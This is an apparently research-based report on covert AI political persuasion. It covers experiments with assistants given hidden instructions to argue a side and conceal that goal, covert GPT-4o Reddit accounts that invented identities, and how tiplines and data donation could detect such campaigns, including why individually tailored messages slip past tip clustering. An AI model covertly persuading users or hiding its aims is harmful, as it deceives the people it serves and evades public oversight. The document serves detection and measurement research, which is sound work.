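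Other political topics came up even less often. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3 percent. About 0.7 percent concerned the midterm elections, although the experiment ran until five weeks before the vote. Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections or voting made up 0.51 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 percent.

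After the eight weeks, the stealth group's attitudes had moved 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the direction the assistant argued, relative to people with the ordinary assistant. The margin of error runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on the same scale.

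Velez and colleagues also treated one survey item, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. Stealth persuasion moved the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved it by 21 points.

### Why exposure doesn't explain the gap

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect on everyone assigned to receive persuasion, including people it never reached. To estimate the effect on the people it did reach, Velez and colleagues divided this figure by how much assignment increased exposure. They counted people as exposed if the assistant argued its assigned side in at least one of their conversations, which is a stricter measure than the one behind the 60 percent figure, which counts any mention of UBI. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people exposed by 51 percentage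 points, so the estimated effect on those reached is 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

The division is valid only if the hidden instruction changed people's attitudes through those conversations alone. If a neutral mention of UBI also changed some people's attitudes, the true effect of an argument is a little smaller than the estimate.

An effect of 0.07 is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. If the stealth conversations had been as persuasive as the open one, the whole group would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations, even though nearly half of it was never reached. The open conversation was roughly ten times as effective as eight weeks of stealth conversations. Limited exposure explains a factor of about two, and the remaining factor of five arises because the stealth conversations were less persuasive.

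A likely cause is that the stealth arguments were short. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else. The models themselves were not the cause, since in a test before the launch both moved attitudes to UBI by more than half a standard deviation when people set out to discuss it.

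Fading may also explain some of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because people's own use of the app determined who was in that group.

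Velez and colleagues found no sign that a larger number of persuasive conversations changed people's views more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings there would be to bring up UBI. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the two groups' views shifted by about the same amount. This test could easily have missed a real difference. If every conversation had contributed equally to the overall effect, the first group would have shifted only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the second, which is well within the margin of error. Many more mentions might still have had a larger effect.

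### What the users noticed

The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

People noticed the persuasion far more in the open conversation. They rated it 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about autumn, and 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be an attempt to persuade them. The stealth version was about a tenth as persuasive and as noticeable. If a company made its assistant argue harder, more users would probably notice, and Velez and colleagues think some would leave.

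These averages do little to help detect a real operation. Researchers can detect a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in perceived bias by comparing hundreds of people who got the instruction with hundreds who did not, but a single user has no second assistant to compare with. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This would work as long as the provider gave the auditors the same model as everyone else.

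### What the experiment leaves open

Some features of the design probably made persuasion easier than it would be in practice. People's views on the topic are easy to change, and participants received payments and suggested questions to keep them talking. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study suggest that the effect could be larger outside it. The instruction was restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be persuasive, which a company could do. A company could also steer which sources its assistant cites. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the study, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small, so nobody knows how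 long the effect lasted.

In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers made sure the topic came up by paying participants to discuss social media with the assistant for about a week. For half of the participants, the assistant had a hidden instruction to play up the benefits for mental health. The other half got a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations at the time and 0.10 three weeks later, and by nine weeks the difference was too small to detect. Concealed persuasion had a moderate effect in this test because participants were paid to have whole conversations about social media, which people seldom do in ordinary use.

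### An assistant and a stranger

A steered assistant already has its users' attention, but it must wait for them to raise a suitable topic and may lose them if it pushes. An agent that texts strangers can pick the topic and argue at length, but about 98 or 99 percent of the people it texts never answer. A covert operator running such an agent has no customers to lose, so it can risk annoying people in a way that an AI company can't.

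The stealth experiment therefore gives little information about the example campaign. It tested brief remarks to people who were asking about something else, while the campaign's 1,000 conversations are about the issue from the start. The effect of the open conversation is probably a better estimate for the campaign, if lowered somewhat because nobody is paying these people for their attention.

The assistant may still be the greater concern, because it has so many more users that it can change more votes than the texting campaign even if its effect on each person is very small. If all 5 million people in the example used one assistant, and it moved 1 percent of them, the effect Velez and colleagues estimated for the imagined ballot measure, it would move 50,000 people. That is 500 times as many as the texting campaign wins over. The true effect could be zero, though, and most users would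 have fewer relevant conversations than the paid participants did.

### The argument from absence

In his November 2026 post, Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the lack of visible effects. His argument can be set out in five steps.

1. In experiments, AI models persuade people better than expert humans do.
2. Every campaign and intelligence agency can get these models, and some have used them.
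3. If the models were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, their use would have visible effects.
4. There are no such effects.
5. Therefore the persuasiveness measured in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world.

For the fourth step, Tadepalli cites the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90 percent of it by Republicans, who lost badly. He reasons that if the messages had worked, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites the low response to the campaign chatbots and the foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, none of which found much of an audience.

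His explanation is that persuasion is easier in experiments because the participants have volunteered their attention, may not hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source. Outside experiments, people can ignore it.

The third step is the weak one because a real effect can be far too small to see in an election result. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical error of 2.8 points since 1998. Stevenson (2026), in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, reports individual errors of more than nine points.

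Suppose the example campaign contacted all 5 million users instead of 50,000, and the same 2 percent engaged. It would have 100,000 conversations and change 10,000 minds. Each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so if everyone voted, the winner's lead would change by 0.4 points. That is smaller than an ordinary polling error, even though the campaign contacted the entire electorate.

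The direction of the error isn't informative either. Morris attributes most of it to turnout models, which pollsters use to estimate who will vote, and finds that the polls reached a fairly representative sample. In his final poll, 9 percent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters who were certain to vote supported Democrats for the House. In a survey of people who voted, 7 percent of Trump's 2024 voters did. This makes a large late switch to the Democrats unlikely, but the two-point difference is within the margin of error, and the effect of any plausible chatbot campaign would be too small for these polls to detect.

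Persuasion could also succeed without causing a late swing. If a conversation changed someone's mind in September, the October polls would already include the change, and the election result would match them. The Republicans' defeat does not show that their messages failed, because they might have lost by more without those messages. Most of the money went to ads, which involve no conversation. Groups on both sides used the chatbots, so the effects would partly cancel out.

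The foreign operations are weak evidence for a different reason. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, proposed in 2020. Its six categories measure how far an operation's content spreads. In the lowest, the content stays in one community on one platform. Higher categories require it to spread to other platforms, then to the mainstream press, and the highest requires a political response or a threat of violence. OpenAI rated none of the five operations in its report above Category 2.

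That is a sensible way to rate posts that need an audience to repeat them, but it can't measure persuasion in private conversations, which can work without being repeated. If the example campaign's recipients kept their conversations to themselves, it would be in the lowest category whether it changed 100 minds or 10,000. Tadepalli also asks whether readers have seen any effective AI persuasion online, which has the same problem because people can see the bots on X but not one another's text messages.

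His conclusion is better supported than this part of his argument. The response rates measure reach directly, and Velez and colleagues had a comparison group, so neither depends on effects being large enough to notice. Together they make it likely that AI conversations have changed few votes so far. But they do not show that a conversation loses its persuasive power once someone outside a study agrees to have it, as he claims in the fifth step.

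Simon makes a narrower claim but reaches a similar view of the total effect. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and he expects bottlenecks like this to limit these systems for the foreseeable future. All of the experimental results are compatible with his view.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives his best guess, with moderate uncertainty, that AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because he counts winning attention and building relationships as persuasion, and partly because he gives more weight to his overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments. That impression rests on what is visible,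 so for private campaigns it is open to the same objection as Tadepalli's.

Linch also describes one case in which AI did persuade people outside a paid study. Researchers covertly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, and the accounts changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where contractors rated its written arguments. The covert accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, which may have helped. But people post on that forum to have their views challenged, so the accounts didn't have to get anyone to listen.

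## What recipients notice and what they send to tiplines

A tipline is an account or phone number that people forward suspicious messages to for checking. It lets fact-checkers and researchers see messages from encrypted apps without weakening the encryption, because recipients choose to pass them on. But recipients forward a message only if they suspect something, and in recent experiments most people didn't notice that an AI was steering them.

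### How often people notice

Salvi and colleagues tested this with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote, so a person choosing at random would pick a promoted book about 20 percent of the time. Afterwards, they surveyed participants on whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured.

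| What the participant used | Chose a promoted book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

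The last column shows the average score. For people who noticed bias, the score is the share of the books they named that the system had actually promoted. People who noticed nothing scored zero.

The covert assistant was less persuasive than the open one, but only 14.6 percent of its users reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured, so the low detection rate mostly reflects users not noticing the bias. Some of those who reported bias would probably have done so anyway, since the published averages imply that about 10 percent of users reported it when the assistant only listed promoted books first and described every book neutrally.

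The assistants did much of their persuading by playing down the other books, either adding caveats or describing them flatly. The conversations where they did this most were the most likely to end with the person choosing a promoted book. The assistants rarely made outright false claims, so a person steered this way has nothing obviously wrong to forward to a fact-checker.

Longer use may not help people notice bias much, since Velez and colleagues' stealth assistant seemed only slightly biased to its users even after eight weeks. A public audience doesn't guarantee quick detection either. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the covert AI accounts on Reddit, notes that moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended.

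People will probably be more suspicious of an unexpected text from a stranger than of a shopping assistant. But even those who realize that someone is trying to persuade them may see no reason to report it.

### Recognizing persuasion without objecting to it

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The survey described the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label modelled on the disclosure that EU law has required of chatbots since August. A third group saw the same label and a notice that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The notice quoted those instructions, including the order not to reveal the goal.

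Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the notice about intent. The AI label probably made no difference because 98 percent of the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The notice, which gave people new information, also made them rate the conversation as more manipulative and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

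People who didn't get the notice averaged only 1.78 on a seven-point scale of agreement with "I feel deceived by my conversation partner," even though the chatbot had followed an instruction to hide its goal from them. A covert campaign also withholds the information most likely to make its recipients complain.

Salvi and colleagues found a similar lack of resentment. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still preferred it.

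### Why a memory is weaker evidence than a message

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also asked participants what they had seen before the chat. In the unlabelled group, 29.5 percent remembered seeing an AI label, although there was none. In the group that saw the notice about intent, 20.9 percent did not recall it correctly, although it had stayed on screen for at least ten seconds and a banner had repeated its main point throughout the chat.

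Errors like these would ruin a survey that tried to measure a campaign's reach by asking people whether it had contacted them. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 users of the app in the example. The campaign has written to about 100 of them, and if those people remember it as well as participants remembered the notice, 79 will say yes.

False memories would outnumber those answers even at a rate far below 29.5 percent. Among participants who saw only the AI label, 1.4 percent remembered a notice about persuasive intent that they had never seen. At that rate, 139 of the 9,900 people the campaign did not contact would also say yes. The survey's estimate of the campaign's reach would then be 2.2 percent instead of 1 percent, and nearly two-thirds of the people who said yes would be mistaken.

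Error rates could be higher in a survey of app users, because it would ask about messages from weeks ago, while participants here were recalling a screen they had seen minutes earlier. The rates could also be lower, because these participants really had been talking to an AI, which made it easy to falsely remember a label. Still, a survey needs an error rate well below 1 percent to measure a campaign that reaches only 1 percent of users.

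People also suspect AI where there is none. *Are you an AI?* (2026) found that clients talking to human counsellors at a crisis service suspected AI use in 0.8 percent of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6 percent in March 2025. They tended to suspect it when counsellors replied slowly, repeated themselves, sounded impersonal or left questions unanswered. A capable persuasive model can avoid all of this, so people who rely on these signs may trust its messages and mistakenly report those of an overworked person.

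Someone who forwards a message may be just as mistaken about who wrote it, but an investigator can at least read the message and compare it with others.

### How a tipline works

Tiplines usually belong to fact-checking organizations, while the reporting buttons inside apps send reports to the platform. A tip goes through five steps.

1. **Forwarding.** The organization advertises a number, and people send it text, pictures, videos or links that they doubt.
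2. **Matching.** Software compares the tip with earlier ones. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two texts match if their lists are similar enough. For pictures, the software computes a short fingerprint that changes little when someone saves the picture in another format.
3. **Grouping.** A tip that matches an earlier one joins its group, so that a fact-checker can deal with many near-duplicates at once.
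4. **Reply.** If the group already has a fact-check, the sender gets it immediately. Otherwise a fact-checker decides whether to investigate.
5. **Archiving.** The organization keeps the tip, the time it arrived and any fact-check. Outside researchers may later receive these records with an anonymous code in place of the sender's identity.

New claims take longer to answer. Shahi and Hale (2025) found in *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* that fact-checkers generally needed a couple of days to check a new claim and reply. In about 66 percent of cases, the tip was outside the fact-checkers' scope or contained too little information to check.

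### What a tipline caught in 2019

The best evidence that tiplines can reveal what circulates on an encrypted app comes from India's 2019 general election, before language models could hold convincing conversations. PROTO, an Indian media organization, ran a WhatsApp tipline for four months and received 157,995 messages. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) compared these with messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups, which anyone with a link could join.

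Of the items shared more than 100 times in those groups, 67 percent of the images and 23 percent of the text messages had also reached the tipline. About 80 percent of the most-shared tenth of images reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, compared with about half of all images.

The software groups different versions of the same rumour well. The largest group of election tips contained 2,121 submissions, in 213 versions and five languages, of false advice about what to do if your name was missing from the voter list or someone had already voted in your place. On average, half of the submissions in a group containing a checkable claim arrived within five hours.

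These overlap figures describe messages that also circulated in public groups. Nobody could calculate the same percentages for private chats, because there was no list of private messages to compare with the tips. Three-quarters of the clusters of matching images had no match in the public groups, which suggests that the tipline picked up some private material but doesn't show how much it missed. *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (Hale, Belisario and colleagues, 2024) notes that end-to-end encryption rules out a representative sample of what passes through WhatsApp.

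### Who runs tiplines now and who pays

Many tiplines use Check, software from the technology non-profit Meedan. According to Meedan's page *Check*, the software powered 58 tiplines in 2025, which served 143,631 people in 34 languages and dialects. Check runs on WhatsApp, Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber, but this list doesn't include ordinary text messages, which the American AI campaigns used.

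WhatsApp's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists 13 fact-checking organizations in the European Union that use WhatsApp's products to answer users. They are in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. WhatsApp says that its fact-checking partnerships rely on reports from users because of encryption, and that it plans no new measures of this kind in the next six months.

Tiplines depend on the finances of the fact-checkers who answer them. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organizations, found that grants provided an average of 46.2 percent of their revenue in 2025. Another 34.3 percent came from Meta's fact-checking programme, down from 45.5 percent a year earlier. Meta also owns WhatsApp, so many fact-checkers get a large part of their income from the company whose app carries the messages they check.

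This money is becoming less secure. Meta was already reducing payments for checking WhatsApp messages in 2024, as Huang and Varnham O'Regan reported in *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom*. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 76 percent of organizations said their finances were vulnerable or in crisis. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped posting in 2025 and only 10 that started. Foundations have paid for some of the research on tiplines. The Omidyar Network funded Meedan's *Cryptochat*, which built and tested a legal and ethical framework for collecting tips with users' consent.

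### Fifty tips that don't match

Suppose 10 percent of the 50,000 people the example campaign contacts suspect something, and 1 percent of those report it. Then 5,000 people suspect something and tiplines receive 50 tips.

The 10 percent is in the same range as the shopping experiment's result, although a survey prompted those participants to think about bias. The 1 percent is a guess and may be too high. Check's figures for 2025 give an average of about 2,500 users per tipline. If the app had one tipline of that size, and the campaign's targets used it as often as everyone else, only about 25 of them would have contacted it for any reason that year.

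Researchers would also learn little from the tips about the campaign's most persuasive conversations. At the same rates, the 1,000 people who hold a sustained conversation would send one tip in total, so nearly all the tips would contain only an opening message. People in sustained conversations have more chances to notice something odd, but they are also the ones who chose to keep talking.

If the campaign sent everyone the same text, 50 tips would be enough to detect it. Each recipient has a probability *p* of reporting the message, here 10 percent of 1 percent, or 0.001. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This is 63 percent for a text that 1,000 people receive and practically 100 percent for one that all 50,000 receive. A fact-checker would soon notice the group of 50 identical copies.

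When every recipient gets a different text, *n* is 1 and each text has a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the tipline. Fifty of them still arrive, but each forms its own group. Fact-checkers and researchers have had good reason to ignore such groups, because they use repetition to decide what matters. Kazemi and colleagues' software sorted the Indian texts into 20,856 groups, and a journalist examined only the 559 that contained at least five different messages, leaving 97 percent of the groups unexamined. When Meedan reviewed tips from India and Brazil in 2021, it likewise looked only at messages that tiplines had received at least five times.

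If the campaign's opening messages are 50,000 paraphrases of one script, software that compares meaning could still group many of them, as it did with the false voting advice. This method fails when the messages are tailored to make different arguments, for example about rent to one person and hospital waiting times to another.

Once a conversation is under way, there may be no single message worth forwarding. Someone who has exchanged 40 texts about her landlord with a stranger might forward the one that mentions the election, which may be a reasonable opinion or a true statistic. A fact-checker who receives it can only conclude that it is true or that it contains nothing to check. Tiplines check whether a claim is accurate, but for a campaign of this kind it matters more who sent the message and how many other people are hearing from the same source.

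False alarms make the 50 tips harder to find. If 1 percent of the app's other 4.95 million users wrongly suspected someone during the campaign and reported it at the same rate, the tipline would receive another 495 tips.

### Changing what tiplines ask for

A tipline could ask people to send the whole conversation. This would show how the stranger moved the conversation from the landlord to the election, and whether the argument used what the recipient had revealed. But sending a whole conversation takes more effort than forwarding one message and exposes what the recipient wrote, so fewer people would do it.

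Another option is to match tips by the account that sent the original message. Each account in the example writes to 100 people. If the 50 tips come from random recipients, there is a 92 percent chance that at least two concern the same account. Two people who don't know each other would then have received different messages from one stranger, which is a much better lead than either message alone.

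To do this, a tipline would have to collect information it often lacks. A forwarded WhatsApp message doesn't include the original sender's number, so the recipient would have to supply it. Organizations would also have to pool their tips. In India's 2021 state elections, six organizations each ran a tipline, and Shahi and Hale found that no user had sent more than one of them material that was later fact-checked. If the 50 tips were scattered among six tiplines that didn't pool them, the chance of finding a shared account would drop to about one in three.

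Matching by link works only if the campaign sends links, and even then it can be difficult. Kazemi and colleagues had trouble grouping links because some addresses were shortened and some pages had disappeared by the time of their analysis.

Software could also match tips by argument, by summarizing the belief each message promotes and grouping similar summaries. Fifty strangers who all raise the same obscure ballot measure would stand out, but support for a presidential candidate would not, since many sincere people write such messages. Hale and colleagues also found that current matching methods work poorly when the same claim appears in different formats or at different lengths.

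The easiest change may be for tiplines to ask about the contact as well as the claim. They could use a short menu to ask whether the recipient knows the sender, who wrote first, when politics came up and what the sender wanted. The answers could make a message useful even if it contains nothing false. How a service presents itself seems to affect what people send. Hale and colleagues found that people in Brazil mostly forwarded long messages to fact-checkers' tiplines but typed short, search-like questions into the election authority's chatbot.

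Any of these changes could attract abuse. Kazemi and colleagues warn that malicious users could flood a tipline or poison its data. A campaign that can write 50,000 different opening messages can also write a few hundred fake tips accusing its opponents. Limiting tips per user would slow this down, but an operator with 500 accounts could send one from each.

### From tips to the size of a campaign

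With better matching, tips could establish that the example campaign exists. Several recipients might independently report messages from the same accounts that push the same conclusion. An investigator could read the messages and follow up with the recipients who reported them.

The number of tips would not show how many people the campaign had contacted, because it also depends on what share of recipients noticed the persuasion attempt and what share of those reported it. Neither rate can be measured from the tips, and campaigns of very different sizes can each produce 50 tips.

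| People contacted | Share who suspect something | Share of those who report it | Tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 5% | 50 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 1% | 50 |
| 500,000 | 1% | 1% | 50 |

A clumsy campaign could therefore look as large as a skilful one that reached a hundred times as many people. The trend in tips is no more reliable, since a news story about the campaign could double the number of tips in a week when the campaign contacted nobody new. An absence of tips also proves little, because at the example's rates a campaign that wrote to 1,000 people would have a 37 percent chance of producing none.

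## Messages donated by users

Researchers could pick people at random and ask each of them for a copy of their messages, whether or not the person had noticed anything odd, instead of waiting for tips. If 10 out of 1,000 donors had received messages from the example campaign, researchers would estimate that it reached 1 percent of users, with a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent.

Researchers call this method data donation. It has two weaknesses for measuring private campaigns: most people decline to donate, and the main tools for donating chats leave out the conversations where these campaigns take place.

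### From the donor's phone to the researchers

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, in a format they can pass on. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025), in *Can't get enough data?*, note that people in Brazil and California have a similar right. In the rest of the United States, according to *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, people's control over their data depends on the state and the sector.

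A donor requests a copy of their messages from the company, which supplies an export file after a few minutes or a few days. This doesn't work for messages that only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt, because the company has no readable text to provide. WhatsApp users therefore export their chats from the app, one chat at a time.

The donor then opens the file in a program that runs in their browser or on their phone. The program extracts the parts the study needs, replaces names with codes and displays the result. The donor can usually delete items before approving the transfer to the researchers' server. In stricter designs, no data leaves the device until the donor approves.

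### Three tools and the chats they collect

*WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes a tool that collects the text of messages without an export file. An interviewer visits the donor, who scans a code with WhatsApp as if linking a laptop to the account. The tool then lists the donor's groups, and the donor unticks any that should stay private. It copies messages from the two months before the visit and, if the donor agrees, the two months after. Software removes names and phone numbers and blurs most images before storage.

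Donors can select a group only if it has at least five members and 15 messages in the past two weeks. Garimella and Chauchard chose the five-member minimum to protect privacy, since it excludes a family of two parents and two children. They acknowledge that the underlying software could read smaller chats too.

Collecting group chats but not one-to-one chats is a reasonable compromise for studying rumours in large groups, but it excludes individualized campaigns. In the pilots, 379 donors in India gave 1,094 groups and 201 donors in Brazil gave 792. The tool collected none of these donors' one-to-one chats, which averaged about 140 per donor in India and 171 in Brazil. Even if all 5 million users in the example donated this way, researchers would find no trace of the campaign.

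Garimella (2025) later released an even narrower dataset from India, Colombia and Indonesia in *Data Donation on Social Media*. It contains only messages that WhatsApp had labelled "Forwarded many times", meaning they had passed through a chain of at least five people. A message written for one person will rarely get that label.

*Development and evaluation of Dona, a privacy-preserving donation platform for messaging data* (Hakobyan, Hillmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that accepts one-to-one chats but keeps only the time and length of each message. Because exporting WhatsApp chats is tedious, the researchers asked donors for only their five to seven most important chats, with close contacts, so the donations would rarely include a message from a stranger.

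A Facebook export contains every chat, including those with strangers. Hakobyan and colleagues excluded from their analysis chats in which one side had written more than 90 percent of the words, so that advertisements and requests from strangers would not distort a study of friendships. This removed about three in ten chats from the typical Facebook donation. The same rule would remove most of the example campaign, since 49,000 of its 50,000 targets never hold a sustained conversation.

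*Designing and Testing a Mobile Application for Collecting WhatsApp Chat Data* (Schaffner et al., 2024) describes an iPhone app that gives donors more control. The app reads an exported chat on the phone and keeps the dates, the number of messages from each person and the domain of each link, such as youtube.com. Donors choose which chats to share and can remove links from the list. Ten people shared 36 chats, more than 80 percent of them between two people, so this design can reach one-to-one conversations. But only about 1 percent of messages contained a link, even though the researchers had asked for the chats that participants used most or that had many links.

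| Tool | What researchers receive | One-to-one chats | What they would see of the example campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Explorer | Text and blurred images | None | Nothing |
| Dona, WhatsApp | Times and lengths | Close contacts | Almost always nothing |
| Dona, Facebook | Times and lengths | All | A short, one-sided chat with no text |
| Schaffner and colleagues' app | Message counts, dates, link domains | Those the donor picks | Counts and any link domains, if the donor picks that chat |

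### Asking only for conversations that strangers began

A tool built for this subject could collect the full text of a much smaller set of chats. A program on the phone would keep only conversations that someone outside the donor's contacts had started, and the donor would review them. This would leave out friends, family and colleagues. The remaining chats would be with senders such as couriers, a clinic, the buyer of an old bicycle and perhaps a campaign, who would still not have consented.

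The filter would miss several kinds of persuasion. It excludes conversations that the target began, such as a chat opened from an advertisement or a question to a steered assistant. It also excludes messages from a friend's account that a campaign has hijacked. And it can't recover messages that people have deleted, and there may be many of these if people find political texts annoying.

The most serious gap is that the filter misses strangers who have since become contacts, because an address book shows only whom the donor knows today. People may save the name of someone they talk to for weeks, so the filter would tend to lose the longest conversations, including most romance scams. Researchers could partly fix this by also asking for chats with saved contacts whom the donor has never met in person.

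The sample would also have to be large. Among 1,000 random donors, about ten would have heard from the example campaign, which is enough for a rough estimate of its reach. But there would be only an 18 percent chance that any of the 1,000 had had a sustained conversation with it, and a 9 percent chance that two of the ten had heard from the same account. With 5,000 donors, about 50 would have heard from the campaign, and the chance that two of them had heard from the same account would be 92 percent, as with the 50 tips.

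### Donated chatbot histories

A steered assistant is easier to study through data donation because an export of the user's history contains both sides of every conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses histories that 300 people obtained through their GDPR right of access. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from the histories of 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

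Donated chat histories can reveal rare events. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the donated histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users to records of 712,930 submissions to paid online studies. The users had ChatGPT's help with 1 percent of the submissions, and 68 percent of the users had got its help at least once. When the researchers asked a broader sample directly, only 11 percent said they had ever used AI on a study. The gap is partly because the broader sample included people who seldom use ChatGPT.

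Researchers could look for steering in a similar way, by counting how often an assistant raises a subject that the user did not. Velez and colleagues' stealth assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations. In a collection of 202,590 conversations, that rate would produce nearly 6,900 mentions, which would stand out if the same assistant had hardly mentioned the subject a year earlier. Researchers would have to guess which subject to count, or compare many subjects over time. They would also rely on an export file from the company under investigation, though donors could check it against what appears on their screens.

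### How many people donate

Many more people agree to donate their data than actually do. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users for two sets of data. About 80 percent were willing, but only about a third of those succeeded in donating, which is roughly 27 percent of everyone asked. Rodewald and colleagues write that the donation rate typically doesn't exceed 25 percent when the request comes at the end of a survey.

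Wedel and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, found a lower donation rate. They offered 2,318 Germans €5 for a first donation from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook or Instagram and €3 for each further one, and 12.8 percent donated. About half a year later, 14 percent of those still in the study donated, but 68 percent of the first-round donors did not donate again. Facebook also changed the layout of its files during the second round, so the researchers lost an unknown number of donations.

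Many of the ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' research also stopped after one donation. Of the 767 who had donated their chat histories for an earlier study, only 425 (55 percent) later donated their records of paid studies.

Garimella and Chauchard first sought WhatsApp donations from a random sample of people in one district of Uttar Pradesh, India. The donation rate never passed 15 percent, partly because more than half of the people approached had no smartphone, no mobile data or too little WhatsApp activity to qualify. The researchers abandoned this approach after six days and hired 35 local people to recruit about ten donors each, with quotas for different groups. This was much cheaper, but nobody recorded how many people refused, and a contact rate from such a sample can't be generalized to all users with a known margin of error.

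At Wedel and colleagues' first-round rate, researchers would have to ask about 7,800 people to get 1,000 donors. Better recruitment helps only a little. In *Can tailored recruitment messaging increase digital trace data donation compliance?*, de León, Votta and colleagues (2026) sent people who refused a follow-up message that addressed their reasons, and about 5 percent of those people changed their minds.

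### If the people contacted donate less often

Donated messages give a biased estimate if people the campaign contacted are more or less willing to donate than everyone else, for example because they are embarrassed by what they told a stranger. A low donation rate doesn't bias the estimate by itself.

Suppose researchers ask 10,000 users of the app in the example to donate their messages. The campaign has written to 100 of them, and 20 percent of those users agree, compared with 40 percent of the other 9,900.

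- Donors whom the campaign contacted: 100 × 0.20 = 20
- Other donors: 9,900 × 0.40 = 3,960
- Apparent contact rate: 20 ÷ 3,980 = 0.5 percent

The estimate is half the true rate of 1 percent. If *p* is the true contact rate and *r* is the donation rate of contacted people divided by that of everyone else, the apparent rate is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*), which is close to *rp* when *p* is small. Only the ratio of the donation rates matters, so rates of 2 and 4 percent would give the same wrong answer as 20 and 40 percent. Asking ten times as many people would narrow the margin of error around 0.5 percent without moving the estimate closer to 1 percent.

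The bias could also go the other way. If 60 percent of contacted people donated because they had something to show, the apparent rate would be 1.5 percent. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected chat logs from users of the companion service Character.AI. It found that people who had used the service for longer or disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people who used it more intensively were less likely.

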